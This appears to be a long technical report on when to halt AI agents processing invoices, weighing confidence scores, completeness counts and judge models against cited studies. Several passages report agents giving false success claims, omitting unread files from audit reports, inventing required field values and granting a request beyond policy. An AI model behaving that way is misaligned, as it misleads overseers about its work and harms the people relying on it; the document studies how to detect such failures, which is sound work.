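Li and colleagues report results for two confidence thresholds that a company could use. A trigger that fires when final confidence is below 0.8 has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.46. At 0.9, precision falls to 0.88 and recall rises to 0.76. These figures are impressive, but on average 62% of the runs failed. Precision would probably be lower if failures were rarer, for example if only 5% of a company's invoices failed.

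At the 0.8 threshold, the trigger catches 46% of the 62 failing runs in every 100 research runs, or 28.5. Those make up 95% of the runs it stops, so it stops 30.0 in all, including 1.5 of the 38 good runs, a false-halt rate of 3.95%. If the same rates held for 10,000 invoices, 500 of them failing, the trigger would catch 230 failures and stop about 375 of the 9,500 good invoices, so its precision would be 230/605, or 0.38. At the 0.9 threshold, it would catch 380 failures, but the false-halt rate is 16.9%, so it would also stop about 1,606 good invoices and its precision would fall to 0.19.

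| Confidence read | Halt if below | Recall | Precision, 62% failing | Implied false-halt rate | Precision, 5% failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.8 | 62% | 68% | 48% | 6% |
| Halfway | 0.9 | 96% | 64% | 88% | 5% |
| At the end | 0.8 | 46% | 95% | 4% | 38% |
| At the end | 0.9 | 76% | 88% | 17% | 19% |

This is only an illustration, because its inputs are averages over 15 settings, and averages of precision and recall don't combine exactly. An agent that fails on only 5% of its tasks may also state its confidence quite differently when it fails.

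If the rates did carry over, both end-of-run triggers would save money with L/C at 9, since they stop 1.6 and 4.2 good invoices for each failure caught. The halfway triggers would lose money because they stop about 15 and 17. To use an end-of-run trigger, the harness would have to request the agent's final confidence before the agent posts the payment.

Confidence probably reveals failures better in the research tasks than it would in invoice processing. Li and colleagues followed the agent set-up in *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose prompt forbids the agent to answer that it couldn't find anything. An agent that has found nothing must therefore guess, and it can give that guess a low confidence score. An invoice agent would normally report a missing purchase order, so its remaining failures would be wrong matches, which are likely to come with higher confidence.

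### Restart afterwards or step in earlier?

Two published methods use an agent's stated confidence at different moments. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes AUQ, which acts during the run. At each step the agent states its confidence and explains its doubts. If confidence is below a threshold, the harness holds the action, asks the model to address those doubts, samples three new proposals and picks the one with the most support, weighted by confidence. On simulated household tasks, this raised the success rate from 63.6% to 74.3%: 14.3% of tasks changed from failure to success, and 3.6% from success to failure. But reconsidering often raised confidence more in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, so a later halt trigger would rely on inflated confidence scores.

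BrowseConf checks the agent's confidence only after the agent has answered. If the confidence is below a threshold, the agent starts again, up to ten attempts in all. In one version, the prompt lists the rejected answers and asks for a different one. Ou and colleagues used separate questions to set the threshold at the lowest confidence above which accuracy beat the overall average by a chosen percentage. With gpt-oss-120b, the version that lists rejected answers raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 54.5%, using 3.9 attempts per question on average. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%.

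Li and colleagues reran restarting and AUQ with two models on the three research benchmarks. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case. The test doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two methods also use different thresholds and repairs. The result does fit the rest of their evidence, since an agent that already changes direction by itself gains little from an unreliable signal to do so. Restarting also suits web research because a discarded search has no consequences. Restarting an invoice run is as safe only if the agent hasn't yet changed the ledger or a purchase order.

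### Can training or arithmetic correct overconfidence?

Agents usually report far more confidence than their success rates justify. Halfway through the research runs, their mean stated confidence was 77%, and at the end it was still 65%, but only about 31% of the runs succeeded. On software tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of each model review the finished work. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate against an actual 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for a forecast before they began command-line tasks and found overconfidence of 13 to 41 points, with the largest gap in a small model. In one run described in *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its method was scoring about 17 and the baseline 3,395.

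A company can correct a consistent bias in an agent's stated confidence by recording the confidence and outcome of a few hundred checked runs, then replacing each band of confidence with its observed success rate. For example, Ou and colleagues found that 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's BrowseComp answers were correct when it stated 90% to 94% confidence. That stated confidence implies a 6% to 10% chance of error, which is at or below the 10% halt threshold for invoices. The corrected chance of error is 47%, far above it.

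Such a correction changes the numbers but not the order of the runs, so it leaves AUROC unchanged. This is a serious limit on software tasks, where the reviewers in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.58, little better than guessing. These reviewers could read the code but not run it, whereas agents on TerminalBench saw the output of their own commands, which may explain why the reviewers did so much worse. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad work, so subtracting a fixed amount from each would have had the same effect. Gemini's and Claude's fell further on bad work, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

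Correcting the agent's confidence at each step doesn't help much, because accurate confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely the whole run is to be free of errors. Suppose a run has ten steps and the agent correctly gives each one a 95% chance of being free of errors. If errors occur independently, about 60% of runs will have none. That share rises to 95% if all the errors occur in the same runs, and falls to 50% if no run has more than one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a different counterexample and reports that errors in real runs were linked. It also reports that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A company should try that baseline first, because it only requires counting steps.

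Training can make an agent's stated confidence match its success rate more closely and better rank runs that will succeed above runs that will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks with a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² at each step, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The model earns the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. When that chance is 80%, stating 0.8 earns 0.84 on average, and stating 1.0 earns 0.80. The calibration error, which is the average distance between stated confidence and the actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps, which measures the ranking, rose by 0.05 to 0.10.

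Most of that gain came from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task remained difficult. Each invoice normally gets a single attempt, so spotting the hard ones is still useful, but a company could send those to a clerk before the agent starts.

### Confident errors

Suppose a fraudster has persuaded someone to change Northgate's account number in the supplier file. The agent looks up the number, copies it correctly and reports 98% confidence. The token probabilities are high because the number appears in the text. Ten repeated runs read the same file and give the same number, so the semantic entropy is 0 and the lead is 1. Every measure indicates high confidence, yet the payment goes to the fraudster. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy detects answers that vary arbitrarily and does not address errors that a model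 makes consistently.

Agents often accept false information. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, edited the search results that 14 models received, replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former German chancellor for the current one. The agents gave the wrong answer 68% of the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without a search, they switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time. In some runs the model questioned the result in its written reasoning, or even mentioned the right answer there, but still gave the wrong one in its final reply without a warning. Four frontier models did somewhat better but still adopted about half of the false answers.

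An agent's confidence does not reliably fall when it fails without raising an error. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a correct passage, with or without two passages that contradicted it. Adding the contradictory passages left average confidence about the same but raised calibration error by about a third. Adding irrelevant passages raised confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect for search in a 3-billion-parameter model. On general-knowledge questions that the model got wrong both with and without tools, its mean confidence was 88% without tools and 95% after it was trained to search the web. Training it to run code had the opposite effect on mathematics problems, lowering its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87% on one test. The researchers suggest that a program's output gives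 the model firm feedback, while search results supply noisy text that looks like support. All these models are small, and larger ones may react more to a contradiction.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the invoice case. Agents answered questions about small business tables, and a program between the agent and its tools altered some results without raising an error, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. The source tables stayed correct, so an agent could have found the mistake by looking again. Across three agent frameworks, success rates fell from 92–99% to 59–67%. Running the task a second time helped when the program had altered only one result. When it kept altering results, some agents checked, received more false data and adopted the wrong answer. Rechecking the altered supplier file would fail in the same way,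 so the company would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a call to Northgate on a phone number it already had.

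## Can a count of missing work justify a halt?

A completeness ratio (work done divided by work due) can reveal missing work however confident the agent is. If the agent posts only nine lines of a fourteen-line invoice, the harness can find the gap without asking the agent, provided it gets the total of fourteen from another source. The amount of work due is usually harder to establish than the amount done.

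### Where the denominator comes from

Four completeness ratios are useful for agents:

| Ratio | In the invoice pipeline | Best source of the denominator | If the agent supplies the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records out / records in | Invoices posted / invoices received | The mail server's own count | Invoices it never opened disappear from both numbers |
| Required fields filled / fields required | Supplier, order number, amount and date | A list of fields fixed in advance | It can leave out a field it cannot fill |
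| Subtasks done / subtasks asked | Match the order, post the payment, notify the supplier | The written instructions | A subtask missing from its plan never counts as undone |
| Changes found in the system of record / changes claimed | Payments in the ledger / payments reported | The agent's report, by definition | The ratio exposes false claims but not work the agent neither did nor claimed |

If the agent reports nine lines from the fourteen-line invoice and the ledger contains nine, the last ratio is 1.00. To detect that five lines are missing, the company has to divide by the number of lines on the invoice instead.

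*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong when the only account of the work is the agent's own. GPT-5.6-terra was assigned a security audit of a program with 100 files. It opened 75, and its report listed the areas it had covered without mentioning the other 25 files. A count based on the report would have found nothing missing, but a count based on the log gives a ratio of opened to assigned files of 0.75. In a check before a software release, the same model opened 136 of 221 files, and one of the unopened files contained a defect the researchers had planted.

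Agents can also stop early because they have no total to check their progress against. In a test described in *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026), an agent had to find the three most expensive items in a shopping cart of 20 and add up their prices. It scrolled back and forth over overlapping views and answered after seeing about 13 different items. The remedy was a written rule that the agent list the items it had seen and answer only when the number listed matched the expected count.

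### Counting in data engineering

Data engineers had the same problem before there were agents. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes the Amazon system known as Deequ, which lets engineers write tests for data much as programmers write tests for code. Deequ defines a column's completeness as the share of records that have a value in it. An engineer can require full completeness or set a minimum. If a sample already has gaps, Deequ assumes each value is present with some fixed probability, computes a confidence interval for that probability and suggests the lower end as the minimum. If 980 of 1,000 sampled invoices have an order number, a 95% interval puts the minimum at about 97.1%.

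The Deequ paper counts a value as missing only where the attribute applies. A notebook has no shoe size, so leaving that field empty doesn't make its record incomplete. Similarly, an invoice for rent may be complete without an order number. The paper treats accuracy separately. If a catalogue lists a red product as blue, the colour field is complete and contains a valid colour, but the colour is wrong.

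Datadog, which monitors other companies' software, counts records as they move through a pipeline, whereas Deequ inspects data at rest. *How we measure data completeness at scale*, by Touffet and Olivier, describes a system that divides each pipeline into segments and notes when a record enters and leaves each one. If ten records enter a segment and nine leave, its completeness is 90%. Each record has a unique identifier, so a retry doesn't count twice. Identifiers would also help with invoices. If the pipeline pays one invoice twice and skips another, the totals still match, but an invoice number is missing from the list of payments.

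Datadog multiplies the ratios for segments in sequence. Suppose the invoice pipeline completes 99% of invoices at the reading stage, 98% at matching and 99% at posting. The product is 96.05%, so about 395 of 10,000 invoices go missing even though no stage loses more than 2%. For parallel branches, Datadog averages the ratios, weighted by volume.

Datadog also keeps its counting system independent of the pipeline it measures. The system doesn't use Kafka, the message queue that connects the pipeline's services, and it kept working during a major Kafka failure. Datadog's autoscaling product, which adjusts computing capacity to demand, uses these counts to check whether its data is complete before acting on it. This check is a narrow halt trigger, since it can block a scaling decision but leaves the pipeline running.

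Late data looks the same as lost data at first, so Datadog tunes its alarms to ignore short delays. Engineers can also override the measurements for a period when the counter is at fault. Touffet and Olivier report that most pipeline problems in recent years showed up in this signal, typically in under a minute, but they don't give a false alarm rate.

### Empty results that looked like good news

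An omission is easy to miss when "nothing" is a possible answer. The developer of Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research, describes such a case in *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026). One Sunday, a user's daily scan scored a couple of dozen items and found none relevant. It looked like a quiet week, but the model's reply had reached its length limit and broken off. A repair function assembled the remaining fragments into an object of the right type but with the wrong labels. The next program didn't recognise the labels, so it gave every item a score of zero. Within three days, two other parts of the software failed in the same way.

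Counting scored items would not have revealed this failure, because every item had a score. The useful count is the number of items for which the model returned a score, which was zero. The developer now recommends a warning of the form "scored 0 of N items" and tests to ensure that the repair function returns only the complete parts of a reply.

*The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet* describes a team of agents that assesses security alerts and posts a card about each one to a chat room. The computer running the main model failed, and the software switched to a backup model as planned. Every request to the backup returned HTTP 200, but the verdicts were empty. The program that posted cards treated an empty verdict as nothing to report. No cards appeared for most of an hour, and the system's developer found out only when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day.

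Every alert should have produced a card, so the ratio of cards to alerts would have been zero and exposed the fault quickly. The developer made empty or partial verdicts raise an error, and now sends an artificial alert through the whole system on a schedule. If no card follows within a few minutes, the developer gets paged. This test also works when no real alerts arrive and the ratio would be zero divided by zero.

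Halting on every empty result would be a mistake in both systems, because some weeks really do have no relevant papers. It is safer to require an explicit answer for each item, such as "not relevant" or "benign", and to halt when answers are missing.

### How many missing invoices are too many?

Suppose the company handles invoices in batches of 1,000 and normally holds back 2% for good reasons, such as a question to the supplier. The ratio of posted to received invoices then averages 0.98. If the holds are independent, the standard deviation of the ratio (its typical distance from the average) is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000), or 0.0044. A fault that drops 12 more invoices lowers the ratio by 0.012, which is 2.7 standard deviations.

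That is enough to notice, but a trigger set at 32 missing invoices would also halt about one healthy batch in 130, or roughly one every two weeks at ten batches a day. It would catch the fault only about half the time, because batches sometimes have fewer legitimate holds than usual, which offsets the dropped invoices.

The count is much less reliable for small batches. With 50 invoices the standard deviation is 0.02, and a single dropped invoice lowers the ratio by the same amount. A rule that halted at two missing invoices would stop about 26% of healthy batches of this size, because that many have two or more holds. Holds may also come in groups, such as when a supplier leaves the order number off a whole shipment's invoices. If they come in tens, the standard deviation for 1,000 invoices rises to 0.014, and 12 dropped invoices no longer stand out.

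The company can avoid most of these problems by recording an outcome for every invoice number: posted, held with a reason, or rejected. Every received invoice should then have an outcome, so the company can detect a single missing invoice in a batch of any size. The outcomes should come from the ledger and the clerks' queue, because an agent could report an invoice as held when no clerk had received it. The check also needs a cut-off time, since an invoice still in progress has no outcome yet.

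After the cut-off, an invoice without an outcome is almost certainly a failure, so the probability of failure is far above the 10% threshold calculated for holding a payment. But a halt may prevent less than €200 of harm, because the company can often post a forgotten invoice the next day at little cost. A halt is worth more when the agent is about to pay only nine of fourteen lines and close the purchase order.

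Comparing a batch with past batches causes a different kind of false halt. In one example from Schelter and colleagues, a check issues a warning when the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from its past average, and an error when it is more than four. If 3,000 invoices arrive after a public holiday instead of 10,000, such a check would probably fire even though nothing is wrong. Schelter and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds may not work for data with seasons or trends, and let users substitute their own forecasts. The ratio of outcomes to receipts avoids this problem because both numbers fall on a quiet day. But if the mail server lost 7,000 invoices before counting them, the ratio would still be 1.00, and only the comparison with past volume could reveal the loss.

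### Complete but wrong

A ratio of 1.00 does not show whether the amounts are correct. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, the model Grok carried the payment instructions into every required document in seven of eight attempts at one task, but its calculations were wrong in all eight. On another task, whose instructions changed partway through, the model Sol updated all the required records in only four of eight attempts. Counting updated records would have caught Sol's four incomplete attempts but passed seven of Grok's wrong ones.

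ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft and several universities, can be used to estimate how many failures a count of missing work would overlook. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as refunding an order, changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to software. Each model attempted every task 20 times. After each attempt, ThinkingBox compared the final database with the one a correct run would have left. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 66.5% of attempts correct, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 241 of the tasks.

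The researchers then examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 81%, the agent had finished normally and called at least one tool that can change records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found a wrong value in 78% of the failures, an unwanted extra change in 43% and a missing change in 25%, with some overlap. A trigger based only on missing changes would therefore have caught about 25% of the failures. Counting surplus records as well would help, since at least one set had the wrong number of records in 57% of failures.

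Two of the failed attempts illustrate the difference. In one, an employee asked for write access to an administration tool. The system returned an error because he already had read-only access, but the agent told him it had updated his access. The agent had claimed one change and the database contained none, so the ratio was zero. In the other, an insurance customer asked for a third payment extension in twelve months, when the limit was two. The agent looked up the two earlier extensions and granted the third anyway. The claimed change was in the database, so the ratio was 1.00, even though the agent should have refused the request.

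A company can't copy this comparison directly, because the correct final database comes from an answer key that people checked for each task. The company can derive part of a key from the invoice, which might require fourteen ledger lines, one payment and one closed purchase order. The recall of 25% could also differ for invoices. It was measured on failures pooled from 12 models, which together failed about two-thirds of their attempts, and many of those failures came from weak models. The tasks are synthetic, and the researchers kept only those with a single correct outcome.

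Adding up the amounts as well as counting the records would catch some wrong values. If the agent posts €18,400 for an invoice of €1,840, the day's payments exceed the day's invoices by €16,560. This works only if the invoice totals come from a source other than the agent's reading, such as an electronic file from the supplier.

### Fields filled to pass the check

A required field may even lead a model to invent an answer. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on inputs that lacked the information requested. One was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but no text from any reply. When asked in ordinary prose how people were reacting, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When it had to complete a form with a required sentiment field, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials. Ten of the thirteen models did so every time.

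When "insufficient evidence" was added as a permitted answer, GPT-5.5 stopped inventing answers and Claude Opus 4.8 invented them in only 9% of trials. The nine open models, all with 26 billion parameters or fewer, still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of six models once the form required a value. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an explanation instead of the form in every trial. This would stop a program that expects a form, but the failure would be visible.

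The kind of field also mattered. A second test gave GPT-5.5 the record of an untranscribed support call. The model picked a mood for the customer from a fixed list in all 20 trials, but it never invented a quotation for the free-text field, where it could write that none was available. A completeness check would count both fields as filled.

Suppose 2% of invoices arrive without an order number. If the field is optional, its completeness is 0.98 and the clerks can see which invoices lack a number. If the field is required, the agent may make up the missing numbers and raise completeness to 1.00. The check should therefore count only order numbers that exist in the purchasing database, and the form should allow "none on invoice". That check would still accept a real number that belongs to another order. Usman designed the inputs to be unanswerable, and the models' behaviour varied between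 the two tests, so a company would have to measure how often its own agent invents values.

### Many checks add up to many false halts

A pipeline that checks records, fields, subtasks and ledger entries soon has dozens of rules, and any one of them can stop a good run. If 20 independent checks each stop 1% of good runs, together they stop 18%.

*SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this for pipelines that send a single prompt to a language model. Its system chooses among assertions, which are automatic checks on the model's output, such as a test that a summary has three sentences. It finds candidates in the successive versions of a developer's prompt. Developers often add an instruction such as "keep it under 100 words" because an earlier output broke that rule, so GPT-4 can turn the edit into a check. The system then looks for a small set of checks that together catch at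 least 60% of known bad outputs (the recall) and flag at most 25% of good ones (the false-halt rate). It is also designed to keep checks for failures that the examples don't contain.

The researchers tested SPADE on nine pipelines with about 75 labelled examples each. They compared it with a baseline that kept every check that flagged no more than 25% of good outputs on its own. In a pipeline that suggested outfits, the baseline kept 67 checks, which together flagged 88% of the good outputs. SPADE kept 40, which flagged 22%, but recall fell from 97% to 62%. In a pipeline that summarised lectures, the baseline kept 32 checks, which together flagged 53% of the good outputs. SPADE kept 24, which flagged 19% and still caught every bad summary. Averaged over the nine pipelines, SPADE reduced the false-halt rate from about 32% to 10%.

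Shankar and colleagues measured these rates on the same examples they used to choose the checks, so the rates would probably be worse on new outputs. Even 22% would be high for the invoice pipeline, which would hold about 2,130 of 9,500 good payments a day. The method is more useful than these limits because a company can set its own limits from the costs of the two mistakes.

Researchers have since looked for better candidates. *PROMPTEVALS* (2025) is a dataset of assertion criteria for the prompts that developers use in such pipelines. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) uses a language model to read the code that will consume the data and infer what that code requires. The paper gives the example of an invented travel company that relies on checks suggested by Deequ. One night the checks pass a batch in which a completed booking has no email address, and the program that sends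 discounts crashes. The next night they reject a batch because it contains the location "GER" and a rare guest category, both of which the company's programs can handle.

PrismaDV beat the alternatives on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, by more than 20 points on one benchmark and more than 26 on another. With invoices, it might find that the payment program needs a bank account number for transfers but not for direct debits. A check that required the number on every invoice would stop all direct debits.

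## What does it show when a checker disagrees with the agent?

A count of records can't show that an amount is wrong, so a company may add a verifier that examines the content of the work. If the agent reports an invoice as paid and the verifier rejects that report, one of them is mistaken, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. How far the company can trust the rejection depends largely on the verifier's evidence.

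Some verifiers read only the request and the agent's final reply. Others read the log of tool calls and results, and others query outside systems, such as the payment ledger. Suppose the agent reports paying Northgate €1,840, but its tool call was for €18,400. Both the log and the ledger would show the mistake, but the reply would not. If the bank rejects a payment an hour later, only a query to the bank or the ledger can reveal it, because the log ended with the run.

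When one verifier rejects an invoice and another passes it, at least one of them is wrong, so the evidence that the run failed is weaker than when both reject it.

### Account, actions or world

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) compared judges that read the agent's account with judges that read its actions. The test used a simulated customer-support desk and a scripted agent that always acted correctly. Mohammadi copied the agent's runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. This gave 300 faulty runs to compare with 100 clean ones. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the clean version.

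A 14-billion-parameter model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those 200 faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so its flags did not separate faulty runs from clean ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But it was poor at checking the reply itself, flagging only 18% of another 50 runs in which Mohammadi had added an invented promise. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions flagged every clean run. A company should therefore test a judge on clean runs as well as faulty ones before trusting its recall.

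A verifier that reads actions also needs a complete log. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, gave seven models the same runs with and without some of the detail. When the log merged several steps into one or hid a sub-agent's steps, about 31% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or disappeared. Removing the earlier history did the same to 20%. Restoring the missing detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. When detail was missing, models that gave a verdict directly tended to get it wrong, whereas models that first had to cite their evidence more often declined to answer. Declining is safer when checking an invoice, because the harness can send the invoice to a clerk.

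A judge can also gather its own evidence. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that carry out checks, such as opening a file or inspecting the state of a system, and base their verdict on the results. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. Judges with tools scored 13 points higher on F1 than judges that only read the record, but still averaged only 72 out of 100. A judge with access to the ledger can still look up the wrong invoice or misunderstand what it finds.

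Checking the final state can also miss faults that are obvious in the log. A refund issued without an eligibility check may leave the database exactly as a correct refund would. If company policy requires two approvals for a payment and the agent skips one, the ledger may still show the right amount going to the right supplier.

### Judges and false success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied whether judges can detect false success. The larger of two data sets contains 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. A text search sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase,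 or neither, counted as ambiguous. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged false claims. But telecom was the only domain with this feature, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning often contained arguments that an action must have worked, in place of checks.

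The second data set contains 1,879 failed runs on AppWorld, where coding agents handle tasks in personal apps such as email and payments. These agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they finish, so the labels don't depend on wording. They wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs. Advani included only agent designs that sometimes write "fail" and left out runs with no status, so the figure doesn't cover every kind of agent.

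Five judge models then read a sample of the customer-service runs under five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a turn-by-turn review. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and the best of them reached 0.63.

Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as proof of completion. Consistent with this, they rated honest failures as more suspect than false successes, although both had failed. But this can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. Even without it, judges had trouble telling from the tool calls whether the work was right.

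### A word counter that beat the judges

Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained classifiers that count words and pairs of words in a run and learn which ones are associated with false success. On customer-service tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of tool calls reached 0.95. A long series of calls that read data without changing anything was a typical sign of false success.

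The classifier's 0.95 on AppWorld is of limited use for deciding when to halt an agent. That data set has no successful runs, so the figure measures how well the classifier separates false successes from failures that the agent admitted, and a company needs no classifier to find the admitted ones. The lack of successful runs also means that the judges' best AUROC of 0.54 on AppWorld is little evidence against them, because a perfect judge would call every run a failure and score 0.5.

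For the customer-service runs, Advani also compared what happens if a company flags the most suspect 10% for review. The classifier had a recall of 72% and the best judge only 13%, but the judge had the higher precision, at 58% against 50%. These figures can't come from the same mix of runs. The share of false successes must equal the flag rate times precision divided by recall, which is about 7% for the classifier and 45% for the judge. The judge's precision was high mainly because nearly half of its runs were bad. The false-halt rates allow a fairer comparison:

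| Method, flagging 10% of runs | Recall | Precision reported | Share of false successes implied | False-halt rate implied | Precision if 5% of invoices fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 72% | 50% | 7% | 5.4% | 41% |
| Best judge | 13% | 58% | 45% | 7.6% | 8% |

At these rates, the classifier would catch 360 of the 500 failures among 10,000 invoices and stop about 513 correctly handled invoices, or 1.4 for each failure caught. The judge would catch 65 failures and stop about 722 correctly handled invoices, or 11 for each failure caught. With L/C at 9, only the classifier would save money, and the judge would lose money. These figures assume that all the failures are false successes and that the rates carry over from customer service.

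These results might not carry over to a new domain. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83 for the simplest classifier, but made a more complex one worse. An invoice company would therefore need at least 50 confirmed false successes of its own. If 5% of its invoices fail, clerks would have to check about 1,000 randomly chosen invoices to find 50.

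The classifier also doesn't check the invoice. It predicts failure from the wording and tool-call patterns that have accompanied failure before, so a new model or a rewritten prompt could change those patterns without changing the quality of the work. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose runs for human review, and checking the system's state directly where errors would be serious.

### Do newer judges do better?

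Advani's judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all released in 2024 or 2025. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on the airline and retail tasks of the same benchmark. Its judges scored about 3,700 conversations by 25 agent versions.

Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.73 when it could see the tool calls and the customer's goal. Of the runs it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all runs. A judge that rated how satisfying the conversation felt, without seeing the tool calls or the goal, reached only 0.49. People did no better when they rated satisfaction. Three raters scored 150 conversations, and 57.5% of those they found satisfying had failed, almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample.

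So judges can do better than 0.65. But better models may not explain all of the improvement to 0.73, because Bodhwani and colleagues counted every failure, including those the agent admitted, which are easier to recognise. A judge is still a weak basis for sending payments if one in five of the runs it accepts has failed.

Judges do much better when they can see the results of the work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs in which agents operated phone apps, and people labelled each run as a success or a failure. A simple judge that saw up to 48 screenshots from a run agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. Screenshots show part of the app's state, such as whether a calendar entry exists. The type of error depended on the model used as the judge, with one tending to pass failed runs and another to reject successful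 ones.

Even a judge with 90.9% accuracy would wrongly halt many invoice payments. About half of the phone runs had failed, but failures may be much rarer among invoices. If 5% of 10,000 invoices failed and the judge made errors on 9.1% of good and bad runs alike, it would catch about 455 of the 500 failures but also stop about 865 good payments. Only about 34% of its halts would be correct.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports better results, but on an easier problem, where a model's scores improved the choice among several attempts at the same task. Choosing the best attempt requires only a ranking, whereas halting a single run requires judging that it is bad enough to stop.

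### If either flags, or only if both do

If one verifier misses too many failures, a company may add a second. Suppose each misses 20% of failing runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The company can halt a run if either verifier flags it, or only if both do.

Under the either rule, a failure gets through only if both verifiers miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of failures. If their errors are correlated, a failure that one misses is more likely to get past the other as well. With m as the miss rate and ρ as the correlation, both miss a failure with probability

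**m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)**.

With ρ at 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%, three times the rate for independent errors. The same formula gives the chance that both verifiers flag a good run, which is 0.25% for independent errors and 2.6% with ρ at 0.5. The either rule stops a good run if at least one verifier flags it, so its false-halt rate is 5% + 5% minus the chance that both flag it. That is 9.8% for independent errors and 7.4% with ρ at 0.5.

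The table applies both rules to 10,000 invoices, using €180 for L and €20 for C and leaving out the cost of running the verifiers:

| Rule | Correlation | Failures missed | Good runs stopped | Daily gain, 5% failing | Daily gain, 1% failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | n/a | 20% | 5% | €62,500 | €4,500 |
| Either flags | 0 | 4% | 9.8% | €67,900 | −€2,000 |
| Either flags | 0.5 | 12% | 7.4% | €65,200 | €1,200 |
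| Both flag | 0 | 36% | 0.25% | €57,100 | €11,000 |
| Both flag | 0.5 | 28% | 2.6% | €59,800 | €7,800 |

The either rule is best when 5% of invoices fail, because the extra failures it catches outweigh the extra good payments it holds. When only 1% fail, the both rule is best, and the either rule does worse than a single verifier. Correlation makes each rule behave more like a single verifier, so it reduces the benefit of whichever rule suits the company.

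### How often do models make the same mistake?

Verifiers from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

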